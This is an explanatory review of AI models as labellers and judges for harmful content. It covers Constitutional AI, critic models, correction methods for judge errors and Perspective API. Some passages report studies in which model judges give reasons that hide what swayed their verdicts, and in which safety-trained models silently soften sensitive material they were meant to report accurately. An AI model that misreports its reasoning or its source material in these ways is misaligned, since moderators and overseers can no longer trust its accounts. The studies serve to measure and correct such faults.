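Developers who wanted a harmless chatbot used to pay people to compare pairs of answers and pick the less harmful one, often tens of thousands of times. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic, replaced these harmlessness labels with a model's own judgements, guided by short written principles. The first stage produces better answers for the model to imitate:

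1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request meant to provoke harm. In the paper's example, someone wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The researchers tell the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The model's critique is that hacking into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
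3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the critique and now advises against the idea. It goes through the critique and revision steps four times for each request.
4. The researchers train a new model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage replaces human preferences with a model's:

1. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request.
2. A feedback model reads both answers and a principle, and chooses the less harmful one. The researchers record its probability for each option, so a 70–30 preference counts for less than a 99–1 preference.
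3. A preference model learns from these comparisons to give any answer a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot towards answers with higher scores.

People wrote 42,496 of the method's 182,831 harmful requests, and a model wrote the rest. People also wrote the principles and supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, so the method removed human labels only for harmlessness.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in 8,135 tests of harmlessness and 10,274 of helpfulness, and found the models trained with AI feedback significantly more harmless than those trained with human feedback. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because these crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The older human labels came from workers who didn't have this instruction and had often rewarded evasive answers.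 Part of the gap therefore probably comes from better instructions and would have appeared with new human labels too.

The critiques may have contributed little, since large models that revised their answers without writing a critique first produced about equally harmless answers. Bai and colleagues read samples of the critiques and found that they "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms", although the revised answers were generally better than the originals. The method's success is therefore weak evidence that a model's critiques are accurate enough to show to a moderator.

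A feedback model's preferences can also carry over to the chatbot trained on them. After too much training, the chatbot became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful requests. GPT-4 Turbo, a later judge, favoured answers that began with an apology, so a preference model trained on its verdicts would probably learn to reward apologies.

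Human feedback also contains errors, and later work used models to look for them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran an OpenAI critic model on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time, compared with 6% when a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques. The difference overstates the critic's effect on accuracy, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some reviewers may have accepted a bad critique. The researchers did not test whether training a chatbot on the corrected ratings improved it, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the labels.

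### Finding flaws that people miss

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, published before ChatGPT's release, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of long passages, either alone or with eight model-written critiques. Some summaries contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, which people found 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

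The writers of these misleading summaries also judged whether the reviewers' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without, so more than a quarter were invalid either way. But reviewers made more criticisms when they had help. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. A moderation team would have to spend time rejecting the extra false alarms, or it would wrongly remove some content.

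McAleese and colleagues found a similar trade-off in critiques of computer code. Their human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to the human ones in 63% of comparisons. But the model also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did, and McAleese and colleagues call its rate of such problems "still quite high". Reviewers who started from the model's draft caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer, though still more than unaided reviewers. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more false ones, just as lowering a judge's cut-off raises its recall but reduces its precision.

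These results may not carry over to hateful content. A programmer can check a reported bug by running the code, and a reader can check a summary against the passage, but a moderator who reads that a post contains a coded insult may have no comparable way to check that claim.

### Persuasive explanations of hateful posts

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations change how hateful people find a tweet. They chose 100 tweets that three annotators had already labelled, 25 each that none, one, two or all three had called hateful. GPT-3 wrote one explanation of why each tweet was hateful and another of why it was not. Of the 2,400 participants, some rated tweets with explanations and others rated them without. The table shows the tweets' average hatefulness ratings, from 1 to 5, for explanations written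 without step-by-step reasoning.

| Explanation shown | Tweets originally labelled non-hateful | Tweets originally labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

An explanation that contradicted the original label moved the average by 0.4 to 0.5 points. For non-hateful tweets, people found the wrong explanation slightly more persuasive than the right one (3.37 against 3.03 out of 5). Some of these tweets contain slurs, which may make it easier to argue that they are hateful.

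The paper also reports that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. It counts a tweet as misclassified if the majority label differed from the one given by people who saw no explanation. Each majority came from only three people, and half the tweets had already divided the original annotators, so some labels would have changed anyway. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the no-explanation round, which would have shown how many. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence of the explanations' effect.

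Showing both explanations left the averages almost unchanged, but people have to read both. In the version with the longest explanations, 69 of 300 participants didn't scroll to the end.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested the same remedy with people reporting illegal posts. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users who report a post must explain why they think it is illegal. In the experiment, 450 people in Germany reviewed a mock social media feed and chose which provision of German criminal law a post broke. The cases covered hate speech, incitement, banned symbols and drug sales. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, another saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no help. Each person in the first two groups saw two illegal posts, and the researchers made the AI favour the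 wrong provision for one of them.

| Help shown | Correct choices when the AI was right | Correct choices when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI was wrong, the arguments for and against also favoured the wrong provision, so the second group did better even though the arguments it saw were skewed. Plausible mistakes, such as suggesting incitement for a hate speech post, did more harm than irrelevant suggestions.

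Whether one suggestion or arguments on both sides works better depends on how often the AI is right. If its accuracy is *a*, the expected share of correct choices is 0.867*a* + 0.46(1 − *a*) with one suggestion and 0.82*a* + 0.74(1 − *a*) with arguments on both sides. The two are equal when *a* is about 0.86, and below that the arguments work better. This threshold is rough, because the difference between 86.7% and 82.0% could be due to chance. People also took longer with the arguments, at a median of 236 seconds per decision instead of 204. Neither kind of help reliably improved the reasons people wrote in their reports.

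Pointing out particular features of a text may be more useful than suggesting a label. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 people to judge the toxicity of conversations from DICES, a dataset in which many raters judge each chatbot conversation. Everyone saw the label chosen by one demographic group of raters. With no other help, participants matched the majority of all raters 49.8% of the time. Adding a model's predicted label made no real difference (48.2%), but adding short cues about what the group might have missed raised the figure to 60.9%. Cues from another method didn't help, so the content of the cues matters. But the model that produced the successful cues had learned from majority labels, and its cues may have just drawn people towards the majority view, which isn't necessarily a better judgement of harm when conversations divide raters as much as these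 do.

### Why assisted labels are not independent evidence

People who review a model's labels often adopt them. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues on themes in community conversations, 40% of GPT-4's labels matched those chosen by at least three of five unaided workers. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, this share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface displayed them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the shift. Workers who saw suggestions also generally reported more confidence in their answers.

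A simple formula shows how this affects a validation study. If unaided people would match the model on a share *u* of items, and would adopt its label on a share *s* of the others, then

measured agreement = u + (1 − u)s

If *u* is 0.70 and *s* is 0.50, agreement rises from 70% to 85% even though the model's labels haven't changed. The figures from Schroeder and colleagues imply that *s* was roughly 0.7 to 0.8, assuming that suggestions never led workers to reject a label they would have chosen on their own.

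Reviewers are also more likely to miss the model's mistakes when those mistakes are plausible. A reviewer will probably correct a model that calls a cake recipe hateful, but may accept its misreading of an ambiguous joke. The corrected labels then still contain the errors that a validation study needs to find. They may be better than the model's original labels, and a platform can reasonably use them for moderation. But to measure accuracy, it needs a separate sample that people labelled without seeing the model's suggestions.

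Taking the suggestions from a model other than the one being evaluated doesn't fully remove the bias. Llama's labels had an average F1 score of 0.44 against the unaided workers' labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's, so reference labels influenced by GPT-4 would probably inflate Llama's score too.

High agreement among the reviewers doesn't show that their judgments are reliable, because they all saw the same suggestions. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the share of those labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38%.

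*More Than Sum of Its Parts*, a study of hate speech, found no such increase in agreement. Kappa between annotators was 0.59 when they had a model's hints and 0.57 when they labelled 500 new items without them, and the paper concludes that the hints had a negligible influence. But this comparison can't rule out a shift towards the model's labels. Two annotators could disagree on the same number of posts with and without hints, yet call far more posts hateful when the hints label them hateful. A better test would show the same posts to one group with hints and another without, and compare each group's labels with the model's.

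### Is the stated reason the real one?

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what produced the verdict. Suppose a judge flags the bus-lane comment and cites the jibe about pensioners' memory. If it still flags the comment after someone deletes the jibe, the jibe wasn't necessary to the verdict, and the explanation is at least incomplete. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applied this idea to question-answering models by comparing the concepts that most affect an answer with those the explanation mentions. It found that explanations could be plausible but unfaithful.

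Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Six models chose the better of two answers and gave a short reason. The researchers labelled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. The "shift" in the table is how many percentage points more often a judge chose the first answer when it had the newer date. "Mentioned" is the share of reasons that referred to the date.

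| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: mentioned | Creative writing: shift | Creative writing: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

A moderator reading GPT-4o's reasons could not have told that the date mattered. Gemma's and Qwen's reasons often mentioned the date for factual answers, but it influenced their judgments no less. Preferring recent factual answers can be sensible, since knowledge changes. The preference is harder to defend in creative writing, where Claude 3 Haiku's shift was 71 points even though its reasons never mentioned the date.

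The test used 100 pairs of answers of each kind and models from 2025 or earlier, and none of the material concerned harm. The judges also had to keep their reasons short, so they may have left out some influences on their verdicts. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a judge's explanation as complete.

The judge in this experiment had to give its verdict before its reason. A language model generates text in order, so the written reason can't have influenced the verdict. Asking for the reason first makes influence possible, but the model may already be likely to give one verdict and then write a reason that supports it.

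Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model's explanations more faithful. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied how models silently alter unsafe or sensitive material that they are supposed to report accurately. Every safety-trained model in the study did this to some degree, and step-by-step reasoning made the problem worse by adding more elaborate justifications. The study did not test judges, but a moderator who reads only a model's account of a post could see a softened version of the post.

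*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) supports the objection that existing faithfulness tests, at least for free-form explanations, measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. A model could give consistent explanations without revealing how it reached its verdicts. Human explanations can't serve as reference answers, because people understand toxicity in different ways and can't always put their reasons into words.

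A more practical approach is to base the verdict on evidence that a person can check. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that irrelevant cues could change judges' verdicts and reasons even for identical summaries. It also tests a procedure in which the judge first writes notes on each criterion, citing passages from the text, and then scores the text from those notes alone, without changing them. The judge could still choose its evidence selectively, so a reviewer needs to see the whole post as well as the cited passages.

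## How do labelling errors distort results, and can they be corrected?

Platforms and researchers often care less about single verdicts than about a rate, such as the share of a model's answers that are harmful. A judge's errors usually make the share it flags higher or lower than the true rate. Anyone who knows the judge's recall and specificity can calculate the true rate from the flagged share.

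Suppose a judge flags 40% of a model's answers (the numbers are invented). Its recall is 0.90, so it catches 90% of the harmful answers. Its specificity is 0.80, so it wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. The flagged answers are a mixture of the two:

flagged share = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (recall + specificity − 1)

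and therefore

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In this case, the true rate is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. For 1,000 answers, the numbers are:

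| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 257 | 29 | 286 |
| Harmless | 143 | 571 | 714 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

A correction for precision, like the one in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers that the judge missed. Here, multiplying the flagged share by the judge's precision (257 out of 400, or about 64%) gives only 26%, because it leaves out the 29 harmful answers that the judge missed.

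### False differences between models

Now suppose the same judge assesses a second model with the same true rate of harm. The judge's recall is still 0.90, but its specificity on this model's answers is 0.95, perhaps because the second model refuses plainly, while the first tends to begin with "Certainly" and then offer nothing useful. The judge flags 0.286 × 0.90 + 0.714 × 0.05, or about 29%, of the second model's answers, compared with 40% of the first's, even though the two models are equally harmful.

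The correction removes this false difference only if researchers measure recall and specificity separately for each model. If they reuse the first model's figures, the second model's corrected rate is (0.293 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or about 13%. The false difference then grows from 11 points to 15 because the formula divides it by 0.70.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this problem, though with exam questions instead of harmful answers. The divisor in the formula, recall + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when judging answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when judging those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Correcting both models' scores with the recall and specificity measured on only one of them reversed which model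 looked more accurate, with apparently high confidence. On mathematics questions, where the judges' J values were higher and closer together, the corrections worked relatively well.

High agreement with people doesn't rule out false differences between models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that a judge's errors for a given model may all go in the same direction. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of answers can therefore overstate one model's rate by five points and understate another's by five. Without more information about the errors, only differences above ten points are safe to interpret, and leading models often differ by much less.

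### What the correction costs in human labels

A judge can label 10,000 answers cheaply, so the 40% share it flags has a margin of error of only about one point. This margin accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's labelling errors. The true rate of 29% is far outside it, and having the judge label more answers would only narrow the interval around 40%.

The corrected rate has a wider margin, because recall and specificity are themselves estimates from a set of answers that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty as follows:

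variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r + s − 1)²

Here *p* is the flagged share, *n* the number of answers the judge labelled, θ the corrected rate, *r* recall and *s* specificity. The human-labelled set contains *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful answers. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, apart from a small adjustment Lee and colleagues make for small samples.

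If people label 100 randomly chosen answers, about 71 will be harmless and 29 harmful, and the corrected rate will be 29% plus or minus about 11 points. In this example, the researchers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and using only the 100 human labels, which would give 29% plus or minus 9 points.

The correction is more useful with a better judge. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which it gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels alone, assuming that the judge can label an unlimited number of answers. If recall and specificity are equal, both need to be at least 85% when half the answers are harmful. By the same formula, they need to be about 93% when 10% of answers are harmful and 99% when 1% are. For rare harms, the judge's error rate therefore has to be lower than the rate of harmful answers.

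Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat using human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers, GPT-4.1 mini was already accurate enough.

### Passing or failing a safety limit

A developer may only need to know whether a model's rate of harm is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test for this purpose. They first convert the limit into the share that the judge would flag at that limit:

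converted limit = (1 − specificity) + limit × (recall + specificity − 1)

With the judge from the example and a limit of 25%, the converted limit is 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.70, or 37.5%. The test then lowers this figure to allow for uncertainty in recall and specificity, so that a model at or above the 25% limit has only about a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose the model's true rate is 20%, the judge labels 10,000 answers and people label 100. The lowered cut-off is about 31%. The judge will flag about 34% of the answers, so the model will usually fail even though its true rate is safely below the limit. By a rough calculation, it would pass about a quarter of the time, which is about as often as in a test using only the 100 human labels. If the developer knew the judge's exact recall and specificity, the cut-off would be almost 37% and the model would pass nearly every time. Feng and colleagues call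 the loss from having to estimate these two values the "oracle gap".

The tests used toxic comments, hate speech and answers from a safety dataset, with small open-weight models as the systems under test. When the judge was reliable, the method was considerably better than human labels alone at recognising models below the limit. Prediction-powered inference, which doesn't estimate recall or specificity, usually did even better.

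### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct a model's labels by measuring its average error directly:

1. The model labels every item.
2. People label a random part of the same collection.
3. The researchers calculate the average gap between the model's labels and the human ones on that part.
4. They subtract the gap from the model's overall rate.

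Suppose the judge flags 40% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 100, it flags 42, while people find 30 harmful. The judge flags 12 points too many, so the estimate is 40% − 12 points = 28%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the gap / *n* + variance of the model's labels / *N*)

where *n* is the number of human-labelled items and *N* the total. If the model rarely disagrees with people, the gap varies little and the margin is small.

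The method requires no assumptions about how the model errs. If a judge is biased against fiction or misses misinformation, the random sample will contain those errors in roughly the same proportion as the whole collection. This protection depends on the sample being random, so a few hundred examples taken from an older project for convenience would not provide it.

A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ:

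estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (model's overall rate − model's rate in the sample)

A weight of 0 leaves the model out of the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The procedure chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, so the estimate is essentially never worse than with a weight of 0 or 1. In the example, the best weight is about 0.59, and the estimate is 30% + 0.59 × (40% − 42%), or about 29%.

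The table compares the approaches for the judge in the example, calculated from the formulas above and the judge's true error rates.

| Method, with 100 random human labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction using recall and specificity | ±10.6 points |
| Human labels alone | ±8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±6.8 points |

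The first method does worst because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors, and does not use how many of the 100 answers people found harmful. This is an advantage when the labelled set has a different share of harmful answers from the collection, for instance because researchers deliberately added harmful ones. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays accurate in that case and ordinary prediction-powered inference does not. But their correction still requires the judge to have the same recall and specificity on both sets of answers, a condition that did not hold in the two-model example.

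### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on the savings from any method of this kind. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, then adding the judge's labels is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

For the judge in the example, ρ² is about 0.42, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's labels can give an estimate as precise as about 170 human labels alone. The judge therefore reduces the number of human labels needed by at most 42%, however many answers it labels.

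The limit is tighter when the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses. In a safety test, this means that the judge's rate of agreement with people is no higher than the share of the model's answers that are safe. If that rate is also at least 50%, Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can save no more than half the human labels. The judge in the example agrees with people on 83% of answers and the model is safe 71% of the time, so only the general formula applies. But many safety tests involve models that are almost always safe. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful and a judge has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The judge agrees with people on about 95% of answers, which is below the 98% that are safe. Even though its agreement is high, ρ² is only about 0.23, so it would save less than a quarter of the human labels.

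In practice, savings were often smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested several judges on multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-4 on MT-Bench. The maximum saving stayed below half except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

The proof assumes that people label a simple random sample and that the method has no bias on average. More careful sampling can do somewhat better. A team could also accept some bias to gain precision, but it would have to know that the bias was small, and the human labels were meant to establish that.

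### Comparing groups of posts

Researchers often use labels to answer a further question, such as whether comments under one party's videos are more hostile than those under another's. They usually do this with a *regression*, which estimates how an outcome varies with other characteristics.

If a model has the same recall and specificity in both groups, its errors shrink the measured difference between them. With the judge from the example, true rates of 20% and 30% become flagged shares of 34% and 41%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to seven and is easier to miss. Errors that differ between the groups can also create a difference. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. Suppose such comments make up 40% of those under party A's videos and 10% of those under party B's, and people label the same share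 of comments hostile for both parties. If the model's other labels match people's, the share it labels hostile will be about 15 points higher for party A.

Highly accurate labels can still distort results. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), 95% confidence intervals computed from labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time.

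Egami and colleagues propose *design-based supervised learning*, which corrects the labels before they enter the regression. People label a random part of the collection, and the researchers record each post's probability of selection. A small program then learns to predict the human label from the language model's label and other facts about the post. For posts that people have checked, the corrected label is

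corrected label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / probability of selection

Unchecked posts keep their predicted labels. Suppose people check 500 of 10,000 posts, so each post has a 5% chance of selection. If the prediction for a checked post is 1 (hateful) and the human label is 0, the corrected label is 1 − 1/0.05 = −19. This value makes no sense for a single post, but each checked post represents 20 in the collection. In the regression, the large corrections balance the unchecked errors.

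The selection probabilities must be known and above zero, but they can differ. A researcher worried about the labels on comments about border control could have people check 20% of those comments and 5% of the rest. The method can't help if researchers can't draw the posts for checking from the collection they want to study.

### How often do model labels change a conclusion?

Few studies use such corrections. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Joachim Baumann, Paul Röttger and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that tested models as annotators for social science or gave guidance on using them. Of these, 85 recommended using the models, at least in some conditions, but more than half of those 85 did not address how to validate them. Only four of the 93 mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions in later analysis. Advice has since begun to change. For example, *A Methodological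 Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) includes a section on accounting for annotation error.

Baumann and colleagues also measured how labelling errors distort results. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including three on hate speech, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

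The researchers ran each regression twice, once with human labels and once with a model's. They treated an effect as real if it was statistically significant (p < 0.05) with the human labels. By that standard, the model's labels could produce a false effect, hide a real one or reverse its direction.

| Source of labels | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion |
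|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column covers hypotheses with no real effect, and the next two cover hypotheses with a real effect. The overall risk gives the two groups equal weight, so it is half the sum of the three columns. This risk was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, whose labels were hardly better than random ones. Even when GPT-4o found a real effect in the right direction, its estimate of the effect's size was off by about 40% on average.

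The 31% probably overstates how often a model's labels would mislead a careful reader. A p-value that moves from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as a wrong conclusion, although the evidence has barely changed. The risk of error was highest near the significance threshold, approaching 70%. The human results are also estimates from limited samples, and the main comparison doesn't show how often labels from a second human team would have changed the conclusion. But errors remained common well away from the threshold, so borderline results can't explain all of them.

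Wrong conclusions were less likely when a model's labels agreed well with the human labels, but on one task a model with an F1 score of 93% still produced them half the time. They were no less likely on tasks where people agreed closely with each other.

### Why prompts seem to matter both very little and a great deal

Baumann and colleagues looked for features that predict a wrong conclusion. Whether the original difference was significant accounted for 57% of the variation that their analysis could explain. The choice of task accounted for 21%, and the prompt features for just over 0.1%. Yet by choosing among the models and prompts, they could produce a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses that had no real effect. They could also hide 98% of the real effects and reverse 68%.

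These results measure different things. The analysis explained only about 15% of the variation in wrong conclusions, and the 0.1% is a share of that 15%. The 0.1% covers only whether the prompts included worked examples and how detailed they were, not the effect of rewording a sentence. Because the analysis included each model's F1 score separately, any benefit from a prompt that made the labels more accurate would count mostly towards accuracy.

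An average can also hide large changes in individual results. If a new wording turns a correct conclusion into a wrong one for some hypotheses and does the opposite for others, its average effect is close to zero. Someone who sees the results before choosing a wording can pick the one that gives the desired answer for each hypothesis.

The figures of 94%, 98% and 68% are the shares of hypotheses for which *at least one* combination of model and prompt gave the wrong result. With 18 models and five or more prompts, there were over 90 combinations. If 97 independent combinations each had only a 3% chance of producing a false effect, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.97⁹⁷, or about 95%. Real combinations share many errors, but their individual error rates were much higher than 3%.

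Correct conclusions were almost always available too, but a reader who sees only the chosen result can't tell whether it is correct. Baumann and colleagues call wrong conclusions that result from such choices "LLM hacking", whether or not anyone intended them. The name comes from *p-hacking*, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. When the choice was limited to the seven best models, the share of hypotheses for which a false effect could be produced fell to 70%. Researchers can reduce the risk further by registering their models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

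### How well did the corrections and 100 human labels do?

The study compared 21 ways of using human labels. Replacing a model's labels with human ones wherever these existed, and changing nothing else, still gave false effects 30% to 38% of the time. Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced this to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method, *confidence-driven inference*, also cut false effects sharply. Confidence-driven inference has people check the texts a model is most likely to have labelled wrongly, and it reached the usual rate of 5% with 100 human labels.

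However, the corrected methods missed or reversed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture did. This is mostly because they account for the uncertainty that comes with having only 100 human labels. If people label 50 posts from each of two groups with true hate speech rates of 20% and 30%, the difference will be statistically significant only about a fifth of the time.

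The paper's claim that 100 human labels outperform 100,000 model labels therefore applies only to false effects. A method that seldom finds any effect can easily avoid false ones, as the table's row for random labels shows. A researcher about to announce a surprising discovery might accept missing some real effects to avoid false ones, but a missed effect could be the worse mistake for someone checking whether a new moderation policy has increased abuse.

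With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk fell to about 20%, which was lower on average than with any method that used model labels. This comparison favours the human labels in two ways. They came from the set that the researchers treated as the truth, so they contained no errors by definition, whereas new crowdworker labels would. Also, 1,000 texts could make up as much as 70% of a dataset, so model labels could add little. When very few human labels were available, adding labels from a strong model reduced the overall risk.

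In theory, a correction with a well-chosen weight should do at least as well as the human labels alone. The corrections may have done worse here because the method has to estimate both the weight and the pattern of the model's errors from the same small sample of human labels. The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved also suggests that there was often little to gain from correction.

### Newer models and ambiguous texts

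All 18 models predate 2026, and the best known is GPT-4o, so the 31% is not an estimate for current models. Larger models had a lower risk, but the improvement slowed as size increased. Moving from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the 8-billion one cut the risk by about 14 points, and moving from 8 to 70 billion cut it by another five.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports more favourable results for recent models. It repeated the labelling from 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowdworkers, all given the same written instructions. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and more often than the crowdworkers did. Most disagreements between models and people were over texts that the students also disagreed about, and clearer instructions reduced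 disagreement among people and among the more capable models.

This doesn't show that the models' labels lead to correct conclusions, because two people who agree with each other equally often could also reach different results. It does give reason to doubt that every text has one true label against which a model can be wrong. Baumann and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by removing texts on which annotators disagreed. But more than a third of their tasks had only one human label per text, so they couldn't detect disagreement in those tasks, and some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible readings.

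The corrections described above also assume that the human labels are correct, since they pull the result towards those labels. If the human annotators share a bias, the corrected rate will include it, and the confidence interval will not account for it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting a range of results that allows for more than one reasonable label on ambiguous texts. The range will be wide where the definition of harm is vague.

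## What did reliance on Perspective API do to toxicity research?

Correcting a classifier's errors only works if the classifier stays the same between the human check and the main run. Researchers who used Perspective API, the free toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, couldn't count on that, because Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every change. Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 and will shut it down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It accepted requests for access only until February and is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

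### What a score of 0.7 means

Perspective scores a short text between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as threats, insults and identity attacks. It receives no information about the writer or the post being replied to. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation.

Perspective API's scores come from a model trained on people's ratings. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, report that at least ten crowdworkers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation it came from. Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion, but the workers' instructions required only one of the two. A rude comment that was unlikely to make anyone leave could therefore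 count as toxic in the training data without meeting the public definition.

Jigsaw's documentation encouraged users to read the score as a probability. According to one passage, quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, tested the scores on tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They sampled 1,000 tweets, 50 from each 0.05-wide band of scores, and five trained annotators labelled them without seeing the scores. The average score in such a sample is about 0.5, so if the scores were probabilities, each annotator would be expected to call about 500 tweets toxic. None called more than 103 toxic. At a score of 0.7, the chance that most annotators would call a tweet toxic was only about 20%.

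Part of the reason may be how Jigsaw scaled the scores. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it adjusted them on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. In such a dataset, a score of 0.7 could well mean a 70% chance, or odds of 7 to 3. Where toxic comments are rarer but otherwise similar, the odds are lower:

odds of toxicity = score / (1 − score) × toxic share / non-toxic share

If one comment in ten is toxic, the odds that a comment scored 0.7 is toxic are 7/3 × 1/9, or about 0.26, which is a 21% chance. The chance falls to about 2% if one comment in a hundred is toxic.

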